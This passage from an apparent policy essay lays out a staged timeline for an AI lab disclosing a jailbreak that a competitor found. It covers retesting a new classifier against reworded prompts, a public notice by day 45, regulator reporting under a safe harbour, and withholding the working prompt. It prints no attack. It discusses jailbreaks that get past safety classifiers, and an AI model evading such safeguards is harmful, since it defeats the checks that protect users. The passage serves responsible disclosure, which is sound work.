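**Around day 14**, a better classifier is ready, if the work takes about as long as Anthropic's did in June. The lab asks the competitor and an independent tester to try reworded versions of the prompt. If the classifier blocks them, the lab publishes a notice. The notice gives the dates, the affected models, all four severity scores, and any disagreement about them. It credits the competitor but leaves out the prompt. Explaining how the problem was found may gain the lab a little trust, though the experiments on stealing thunder found only small effects. If a journalist calls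 before the notice is published, the lab should publish that same day what it has confirmed.

Under a safe harbour, the lab would also send the regulator a fuller account of why its tests missed the jailbreak. Without a safe harbour, its lawyers will advise caution, and the public notice will probably be vaguer about causes. In either case, the lab should not omit a fact that would change how people see the danger, as Cruise did when it failed to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

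The notice goes out by day 45, CERT's normal limit for software, even if the repair has failed. The lab may need to switch off the affected abilities or withdraw the model before publishing. A fixed date matters most here, because a company with no good repair has the strongest reason to keep postponing. The government could ask for a short extension if publication would endanger people, but should have to give reasons in writing.

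**On day 90**, the lab shares a fuller technical account with outside researchers, provided its rivals have also fixed their models. If the technique also works on a downloaded model, the lab should keep the working prompt private for as long as those copies are in use.
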